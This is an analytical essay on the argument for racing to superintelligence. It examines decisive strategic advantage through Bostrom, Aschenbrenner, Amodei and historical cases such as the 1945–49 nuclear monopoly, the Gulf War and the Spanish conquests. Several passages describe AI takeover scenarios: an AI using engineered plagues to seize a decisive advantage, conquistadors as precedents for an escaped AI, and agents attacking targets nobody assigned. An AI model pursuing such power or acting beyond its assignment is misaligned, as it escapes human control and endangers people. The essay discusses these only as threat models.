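# Decisive strategic advantage and the case for racing to superintelligence

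## From short AGI timelines to a race: the argument and its premises

The case for racing to superintelligence holds that a country, in most versions the United States, should build the most capable AI before its rivals can. It rests mainly on the claim that the first state to build such a system will gain a military and economic edge that no other state can counter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this edge a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Versions of the argument appear in researchers' essays, company policy papers and US government documents.

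Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at least as well as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from programming to diplomacy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans in every domain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It may follow soon after AGI, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. A company with AGI could run thousands of copies of it as researchers. They would build a better system, which would then do the next round of research faster. This rapidly accelerating progress from AI systems doing AI research is called an intelligence explosion.

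Racing means making decisions about frontier AI (the most capable current systems) mainly in order to reach AGI or superintelligence before others do. A government that drops a safety rule because the rule might let China catch up is racing in this sense, but a company that ships models quickly because customers pay for them is not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive two priorities from this definition: a racing state avoids anything that slows its own frontier development, and it tries to slow everyone else's.

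### The argument

Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first state to hold it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival's holding that advantage would be intolerable.
4. The rival is racing, or will race.
5. Racing improves one's own chance of being first.
6. Therefore one's own state should race.

The first four premises follow the assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind most calls for a race. Proponents usually leave the fifth unstated, and it is less certain than it looks. Spies from the rival country can steal a crash programme's results, and the programme can provoke a rival to start racing. Someone who grants all five premises still has to show that losing would be worse than the dangers of the race.

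On the first premise, forecasters disagree by about two decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, all judged in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an evaluation nonprofit, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. The Forecasting Research Institute's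 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives far later medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction). The panel was forecasting a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. These differences explain part of the gap, but probably not all twenty years. The November forecast uses newer evidence, but that evidence concerns one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

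### Why the second premise carries the step

Someone who accepts the November dates has accepted only the first premise. Comparing two possible worlds shows how much the second adds. In both, an American superintelligence arrives on the same day and a Chinese one is due a year later.

In one scenario, the American system produces weapons and cyber tools within months that can disable every other military, including nuclear forces. The Chinese project is then never completed, or is completed only on American terms. In the other scenario, the American system is equally capable, and the United States benefits from its year in the lead but cannot disable other militaries. American firms take markets, American spies read a great deal of Chinese correspondence, and the United States might win a regional war it would otherwise have lost. Then the Chinese system arrives and restores the balance.

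Both worlds have the same timelines and an equally hostile rival, and racing raises the chance of being first by the same amount in each. They differ in what a country risks by being cautious. Suppose a leading laboratory wants six months to test whether it can control its newest system. If whoever is first can dominate everyone and the rival is close, the delay could permanently end the country's independence. If the balance of power returns, the delay leads at most to a period of relative weakness, which a government can weigh against whatever the tests might catch. The country could still lose a war during that period, but governments trade losses of that size against other losses all the time, and such a loss doesn't oblige them to put speed above everything else.

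Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call the second case a race. They argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, which a decisive strategic advantage supplies. Without one, nations are no more in a race than growing economies are in a "GDP race". They add that losing would be less terrible, because the other nations could resist the winner, at least jointly, and might catch up in time. The first reason is partly about the definition of "race", since people spoke of a nuclear arms race for forty years without agreeing where it ended. The second has more weight because it concerns how much the loser would lose. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the promise of complete world domination sets the AI race apart from nuclear and biological arms races, because nobody expects those weapons to guarantee it.

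Proponents often conflate the argument for racing with other reasons to build AI quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and raise economic growth, so the sooner it comes the better. The second is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, may depend on having powerful systems to study and to use as researchers. Both are reasons to build AGI soon, but not to build it first, since a drug would cure the same disease even if a foreign AI discovered it.

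*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys expert statements and calls belief in the second premise the "dominance doctrine". The paper breaks the reasoning behind it into three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts and any gap between the leader and the rest widens at an accelerating rate. Second, the leader turns its AI to military use, developing autonomous drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction, and new weapons of mass destruction. Third, the leader uses these capabilities, or threatens to, to shut down every other AI programme. Without this last step, a slower rival would still reach superintelligence eventually and might then be able to deter an attack. A permanent advantage therefore seems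 to depend on the leader's willingness to coerce others as well as on technology.

The survey describes two other doctrines, each of which rejects a different part of the racing argument. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that people now do, but they do not expect it to yield military technology with which one actor can prevail over all the others, so they reject the second premise. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they deny that anyone will control it. They therefore reject the numbered argument's assumption that a state will "hold" superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge across them.

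### Who argues this way, and how much they claim for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argues that automated researchers would then bring about an intelligence explosion, and that the resulting superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years. He concludes that "the United States must win".

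Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He also expects superintelligence to compress a century of military development into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which explains his claim that a lead of "a year or two or three" might be as decisive as the coalition's.

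But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can illustrate only a conventional victory. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile forces, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring "complete dominance", and says that if the intelligence explosion is rapid, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". That would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. His evidence for it is thinner than for the conventional case, because it relies on technologies that do not yet exist, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or what frictions might slow progress.

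In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this recommendation alongside the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies "win this race".

The position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", perhaps an "eternal 1991". This is close to the dominance doctrine, but more cautiously worded.

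Amodei goes further in his 2026 writing but does not quite claim that the leading nation would gain a decisive advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could put ten million minds on military strategy, ten million more on making drones, and so on. He writes that a nation with such AI, facing one three years behind, could resemble Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Taken literally, this comparison means that each year of lead is worth well over a century of ordinary progress, far more than Aschenbrenner suggests. But Amodei does not argue that AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, and he wants his coalition to "contain and outcompete" the repressive regimes that stay outside it, which implies that they survive.

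Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for competition with China, is more explicit about the limits. US systems, it estimates, are at least several months ahead, and with tighter policy the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous". But the paper warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and it expects an ongoing contest instead. It even allows that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services. By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's test, then, Anthropic's official position describes no race. (Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, and export controls on their chips help it commercially.)

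In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown. In January he had held that slowing was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies eased off (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes his change of mind to AI's growing part in building its own successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He still feared a Chinese lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's essay allows democracies to slow down only by the size of their lead, and warns that Chinese projects would otherwise be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". In November Amodei repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part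 2*).

These texts claim more for a Chinese lead than for an American one. A Chinese lead threatens military domination, while an American lead, at least in the *2028* paper, brings deterrence, bargaining power and time. Different intentions could explain part of this, but the same technology with the same head start should give either country roughly the same reach. If a Chinese lead really would be decisive, an American one should be too, and the *2028* paper is wrong to deny that the race has a finish line. Alternatively, "dominate" may mean winning conventional wars, for which Amodei's example of AI-driven drones would be enough, but that danger, though serious, falls well short of world domination. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but makes the fair complaint that the argument never specifies which capabilities the lead is in, how large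 it must be or how long it would last.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead can spend six months making its systems controllable, but a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner writes, leaves "no margin at all". He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. Much of this safety argument depends on the second premise, since a leading country that could safely come second would not need a two-year lead before slowing down. One part does not depend on that premise. If Chinese developers are more careless, as Amodei believes, then a Chinese lead puts the most dangerous systems in less careful hands, whether or not anyone can use them to dominate the world.

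The proposals differ in what they would do to rivals and in how far they would bind the home side.

| Source | Toward rivals | At home and among allies |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Secure US laboratories against theft of algorithms and models; offer China a nonproliferation deal once US victory is clear | Keep a healthy lead for the democracies; spend part of it on alignment |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries | Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a model; a coalition that shares chips, defences and benefits |
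| Anthropic, *2028* | Stop chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres; tighten equipment controls; deter distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs | Speed up adoption of AI; promote exports of American AI |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both parts | Hold export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety | Independent evaluators inside companies; risk assessments, tests and audits; speed limits on AI that improves itself; a governed pace of progress |

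Nearly everything in the middle column fits the racing state's second priority, slowing the competitor. The first priority, refusing to slow oneself, had largely disappeared from Amodei's essays by November 2026, when he was asking for legal limits on his own industry. He still argues that the rival's position restricts how far those limits can go. How tight that restriction should be depends on what one side could do with a lead.

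## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, so the holder must be able to prevail over all its opponents, even if they form a coalition. A state that could take over the world but chooses not to still has a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage need not be military, since wealth, allies or powers of persuasion might be enough. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. An EA Forum entry (2020) points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

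Bostrom distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a singleton, which the holder might go on to build. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises a singleton as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. A state could hold the advantage without ever forming a singleton, and states could also create one by treaty even if none of them had been able to impose it.

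Grace adds that the world's AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies. If American firms sold the same superhuman model to every government, for example, the balance of power between governments might hardly change. She notes that new technologies usually end up spread among many owners.

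### Narrower versions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the term "decisive military advantage" for the advantage superintelligence would have to give a state over states without it. They require that superintelligence both bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Katzke and Futerman count a military advantage as decisive only if rivals can no longer deter the state that holds it. A state could gain this advantage through a sudden leap in AI capabilities. They allow that slow improvement would also work if one state could develop superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this is unlikely because rivals would use the time to build their own or to attack the project.

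This definition is narrower than Bostrom's, because it covers only war and only opponents who lack superintelligence. For example, a state might be able to destroy all of China's forces but not govern the country's 1.4 billion people afterwards.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, divide military superiority into two tiers. Strategic monopoly overturns the nuclear balance and lets one state impose its will on its rivals. Subnuclear dominance wins conventional conflicts but leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A United States with subnuclear dominance could sink a Chinese invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait with little loss, but it could not march on Beijing, because Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial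 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AI will give any state more than subnuclear dominance. In his view, even massive economic and conventional superiority would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND makes a different distinction, between sudden and slow change. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), is based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd and begins with the possibility of a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike". The strike removes the enemy's ability to hit back by cyberattack but leaves its missile submarines at sea. Mitre expects such a weapon to disrupt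 the military balance "in key theaters", which is far short of world domination. The weapon he describes would not bring a strategic monopoly, though some other wonder weapon might.

His second problem is a systemic shift, in which many armed forces adopt AGI and the basic terms of military competition change. Forces that hide might gain an advantage over forces that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones. Mitre concludes from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. If so, the state that gains most from AGI may not be the one that built it. A government worried about a systemic shift should then probably prioritize its armed forces and economy over winning a race between laboratories.

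All of these terms differ from three looser ones. A lead, such as eight months, is only a length of time and does not specify what the leader can do with it. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from arriving first, and most are modest, like a firm keeping the customers it signed before its competitors opened. Hegemony is the closest of the three to domination. A hegemon sets many of the rules of trade and security, and other states mostly go along, but they keep their own governments and armies and can refuse. The United States was a hegemon after the Cold War by most accounts, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

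| Term | Whom the holder can defeat | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Everyone, even in coalition | Nothing that could stop the holder |
| Decisive military advantage | Any state without superintelligence | Perhaps their institutions and economies, but no working deterrent |
| Strategic monopoly | All rivals, nuclear powers included | Whatever the holder allows |
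| Subnuclear dominance | Rivals' conventional forces | Their nuclear deterrents, and so their independence |
| Wonder weapon (Mitre's cyber example) | An enemy's cyber forces | Nuclear forces, and probably much of the rest |
| Systemic shift | Slower adopters, by degrees | Most of their power, and time to adapt |
| Hegemony | Most states taken singly | Governments, armies and the ability to refuse |

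### Four tests

The definitions suggest four questions to put to any claimed advantage:

1. Over whom does it hold?
2. How large is it?
3. How long does it last?
4. Could its holder use it, and would it?

A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense has to be over everyone at once. An advantage over Iran is little evidence of an advantage over Russia, and an actor with an advantage over Russia and over China separately may not have one over both together.

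The best measure of a strategic advantage's size is what its holder could force others to do. The most important threshold is the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, because a state that keeps its deterrent can lose a war, a province or a market and still refuse to surrender. Below that threshold, a larger advantage brings larger gains but can't force such a state to submit.

An advantage is decisive only if it lasts long enough for its holder to use it, so the number of months required varies. Suppose a leader needs two years to turn its AI into drones, sensors and interceptors, and its rival is nine months behind. The rival will have its own AI well before the leader has finished building this equipment. A brief advantage can still be decisive if the holder can immediately use it to shut down every competing programme, since that would prolong the advantage.

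The fourth question is whether a government could use the advantage and whether it would. It could do so only if it controls the AI (which a private company may own), the AI does what the government intends, and its armed forces follow the plan. Whether it would depends on its values, which also affect how large an advantage it needs. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) makes this point about AI systems. An AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a threat, while an AI built to make living people happy would have to take over by gentler methods, which may require more ability.

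The same reasoning applies to states. A government prepared to kill tens of millions of foreigners, or to lose some of its own cities, needs a smaller edge than one that is not. This might partly explain why Amodei and Anthropic make stronger claims about a Chinese lead than about an American one. But even a ruthless government cares about retaliation against itself. An attacker may also depend on what it would destroy. Sotala observes that an AI gains little by destroying humanity if it still depends on human-run power plants, and a state that wrecked the world economy would similarly struggle to get chips and fuel.

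### Advantages without a sudden takeoff

Early writers mostly imagined a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within a short time. Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but is not necessary, because the AI only needs to be better at some form of attack than everyone else is at defending against it. A fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, since defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. In his example, an AI is better at biological warfare than humanity is at biological defence, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then rebuilds with drone factories it has bought legally.

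An engineered pandemic works better for an AI than for a state, because it can infect the state's own citizens but not the AI. Sotala notes that this is why nations generally avoid using engineered pandemics against each other. A state would need an attack it could aim, such as malware that disables only the enemy's systems. His general point still applies to states, because a state can gain an edge in one skill without an intelligence explosion.

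The usual reply is that a gradual takeoff lets everyone else keep up. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this case in a contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war, because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

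The number is much smaller for a large state. The American economy produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple to match all the others combined, if they didn't grow. Christiano's estimate therefore gives more reason to doubt that a company could take over the world than that the United States could.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that the leader doesn't have to out-innovate everyone else combined. In his toy model, each project either publishes or hoards its discoveries, and can use its own hoard and everything published. Suppose there are twenty projects. The leader makes twelve discoveries a year and hoards them all, while each of the others makes ten and publishes five. After a year the leader can use 107 discoveries and each of the others 100, although the others together made 190 and the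 leader only twelve. The gap grows every year, and grows faster if having more discoveries speeds up research.

The other projects could close the gap by pooling everything they have and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thinks this would be hard, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. That reason weakens once AI systems do the research, since a coalition could run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allowed. He also argues that a successful coalition is itself a project and might gain the decisive strategic advantage.

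Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state of its day could have conquered the entire world as it stood thirty years earlier. If the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, he thinks it would have had roughly a 90 percent chance of defeating everyone else. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years' worth of progress would take between about four months and three years, and a lead of that length might bring a decisive advantage without a sudden jump. Even in this gradual future, he puts the chance that some single project will be able to gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more, though he says he is not very confident in the argument.

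The historical claim is reasonable for 1910 but fails for later dates. With a thirty-year lead, the United States of 2020 would have won most conventional battles against the world of 1990. But the Soviet Union of 1990 had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, some of them on submarines, and nothing the United States had built by 2020 could have stopped enough of them. Since 1945, a thirty-year lead has not obviously been enough, so Kokotajlo's conversion is a good guide to when subnuclear dominance might arrive but a much poorer guide to when a strategic monopoly would.

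Kokotajlo disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it may seem. They require an "extremely rapid" leap, and a takeoff that packs a century of progress into one to ten years would probably qualify, though he calls it soft. They differ mainly over how much warning rivals would have. A takeoff lasting several years gives rivals time to see what is coming and act against it, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a main reason gradual progress would not produce a decisive advantage.

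### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes this as a chance to create a singleton. One option seriously discussed at the time was to build up the arsenal and then threaten a nuclear first strike, and carry it out if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought a truly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's capacity to make the bomb before that state became a threat.

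No other country had a bomb, not even Britain, but the American advantage was much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. According to declassified government figures, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948, and crews had to assemble each one before use. In the comments under Grace's notes, one reader suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

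American officers studied almost the same question, and their findings support the sceptic. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. So even shortly before the first Soviet test, when the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, it could have done terrible damage but would probably have lost the continent it was trying to protect.

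The American nuclear monopoly also gave the United States too little bargaining power. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto, so the talks failed. Two years later Stalin closed the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have kept the crisis from turning into a war, but the American monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade.

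The Americans also did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. A government that plans to use an advantage in its last year has to know which year that is, and the CIA's estimate was wrong by almost four years.

The American nuclear monopoly therefore fails the tests of size and duration, and probably the test of will. Restraint doesn't fully explain why the United States didn't use the monopoly to dominate other countries, because it never had an easy way to do so. We can't know how Truman would have behaved with a thousand bombs and an intact Western Europe.

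Superintelligence could differ from the early bomb in ways that help its owner. Plutonium was slow to produce, and bombs could not design better bombs, while an AI could improve itself and work on many weapons at once. Some of those weapons might disable an enemy without killing millions of people, which would make them much easier to use. Bostrom also argues, in Grace's summary, that a superintelligence acting for itself would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. But in 1946 no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and today nine states have them, so the leader in AI would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

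### The Gulf War of 1991

Figures in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* imply that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost roughly 70 to 170 soldiers for every coalition soldier who died, and almost a hundred tanks for each coalition tank. The two sides had about equal numbers of troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally wants three to five times the defender's numbers against an entrenched force. Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's success to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He stresses that none of this was "godlike", which supports his argument because it suggests superintelligence would not need to produce miracles to give one side a similar advantage.

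In 1996 the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued instead that the technology produced such extreme results only in combination with Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles marked their positions without stopping American shells. Units failed to post observers far enough forward, so attacks took them by surprise. These mistakes let new sights and guns work almost as well as they did on a test range. In Biddle's account, errors lead to far heavier losses against advanced weapons than they did against older ones, and a better-trained army with Iraq's equipment would have suffered much lighter losses and inflicted heavier ones.

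If Biddle is right, Aschenbrenner is too quick to expect that a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would bring a victory as lopsided as the 1991 Gulf War. The rout was partly due to Iraqi incompetence, and a lead in AI does not guarantee an incompetent opponent. The Chinese army has studied the war closely and would presumably dig its tanks in. A superintelligent planner might find mistakes that no human commander could see, and so make a competent army as vulnerable as Iraq's, but that is a further claim about AI, and the Gulf War gives no evidence for it.

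By the four tests, the coalition had an overwhelming conventional advantage over one middling state that had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. The coalition freed Kuwait and then stopped. Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years, under sanctions and American air patrols, until the United States invaded in 2003. The United States defeated his army in weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents. Winning the battles was evidently much easier than ruling the country, even one with fewer than 30 million people. The Gulf War is a good model of subnuclear dominance, but not of any higher level of advantage.

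### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, thirteen horses and a few cannon, and the Aztec empire of several million people fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo uses these cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a huge territory.

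Spanish weapons were certainly better. HistoryNet contrasts iron and steel, supported by cavalry, with wood and stone, and rates Spanish arms superior in virtually every category. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Matthew Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. He denies that guns or horses decided the war, but the reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* finds that claim weak. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman goes further, arguing that military innovations were insignificant in European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He points instead to local support and allies, and especially to Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere.

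It is hard to credit weapons alone for the fall of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, because so few of the besiegers were Spanish. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege in May 1521 and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards were about one percent of his army or less. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat, which Cortés needed in 1520 when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses.

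Disease also did much to help the Spaniards win. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical history, puts the death toll at a fifth to a third of the population. Smallpox took five months to spread from the coast to the capital, where it killed the ruler Cuitláhuac and demoralised the defenders, while the Spaniards were immune. It also reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did.

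Kokotajlo thinks people overrate the role of disease in such conquests. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513 with about a thousand European soldiers at a time. Plague played no part there, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, briefly added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories of the subject. Afonso is weaker evidence than the conquests of Mexico and Peru because he wanted harbours and never tried to conquer the empires behind them. Mexico and Peru are the only cases of the three in which an empire fell, and an epidemic struck both.

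Kokotajlo's better argument is about skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience in conquest, including their sense of whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking their word. Carballo describes something similar from the Tlaxcaltecs' side. They expected an ally who would rule as the Aztecs had, taking tribute and leaving local politics alone, but Spain was building an empire of direct control. They had helped to create a power they could not remove, though they kept some autonomy for the rest of the century.

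Of the three cases, the Spaniards' advantage comes closest to being decisive. It held over two great empires, though not over the world, and the conquerors were plainly willing to use it. But it was large only in combination with allies and disease, and it took decades to secure. In Peru, their puppet ruler Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

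The conquests show that a decisive advantage does not require overwhelming weapons, and that its holder can recruit others to supply most of the force. An AI-equipped state might do the same by offering weapons and protection to its rival's resentful neighbours. But the Aztecs had never seen Europeans and had to guess at their intentions, while the United States and China have spied on each other for decades. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler when Cortés arrived, also had no way to harm Spain itself, whereas China's government could destroy American cities, and an American president would know this before sending forces.

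Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors mainly as a precedent for takeover by an AI that escapes human control. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. This detail fits an escaped AI better than it fits a race between states.

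## How a lead of months could become a large gap in capability

AI may soon be able to design its own successor, which none of the weapons in these historical cases could do. This is the main reason proponents of racing think a lead of a few months could be enough for a decisive advantage. A rival's disadvantage at any moment is the gap in capability between the two sides' AI. The faster the leader is improving, the larger the gap that a lead of the same length produces.

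### The research loop

Suppose a laboratory has a model that does AI research as well as its human staff, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. The copies suggest changes to how the laboratory trains its models, test them on small models and keep the changes that work. After some months, these changes have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or train a smarter model. The larger or more capable workforce then begins the next round of research.

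Each round starts with more researchers but also harder problems, because the last round used up the easier ideas. The returns parameter, r, determines which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time and progress stays exponential. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work required, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, the work required grows faster, so each doubling takes longer.

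| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four months and the third takes three. The times shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into 21 months. If r is 0.5, the doublings take six months, a year, two years and so on. These figures assume that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

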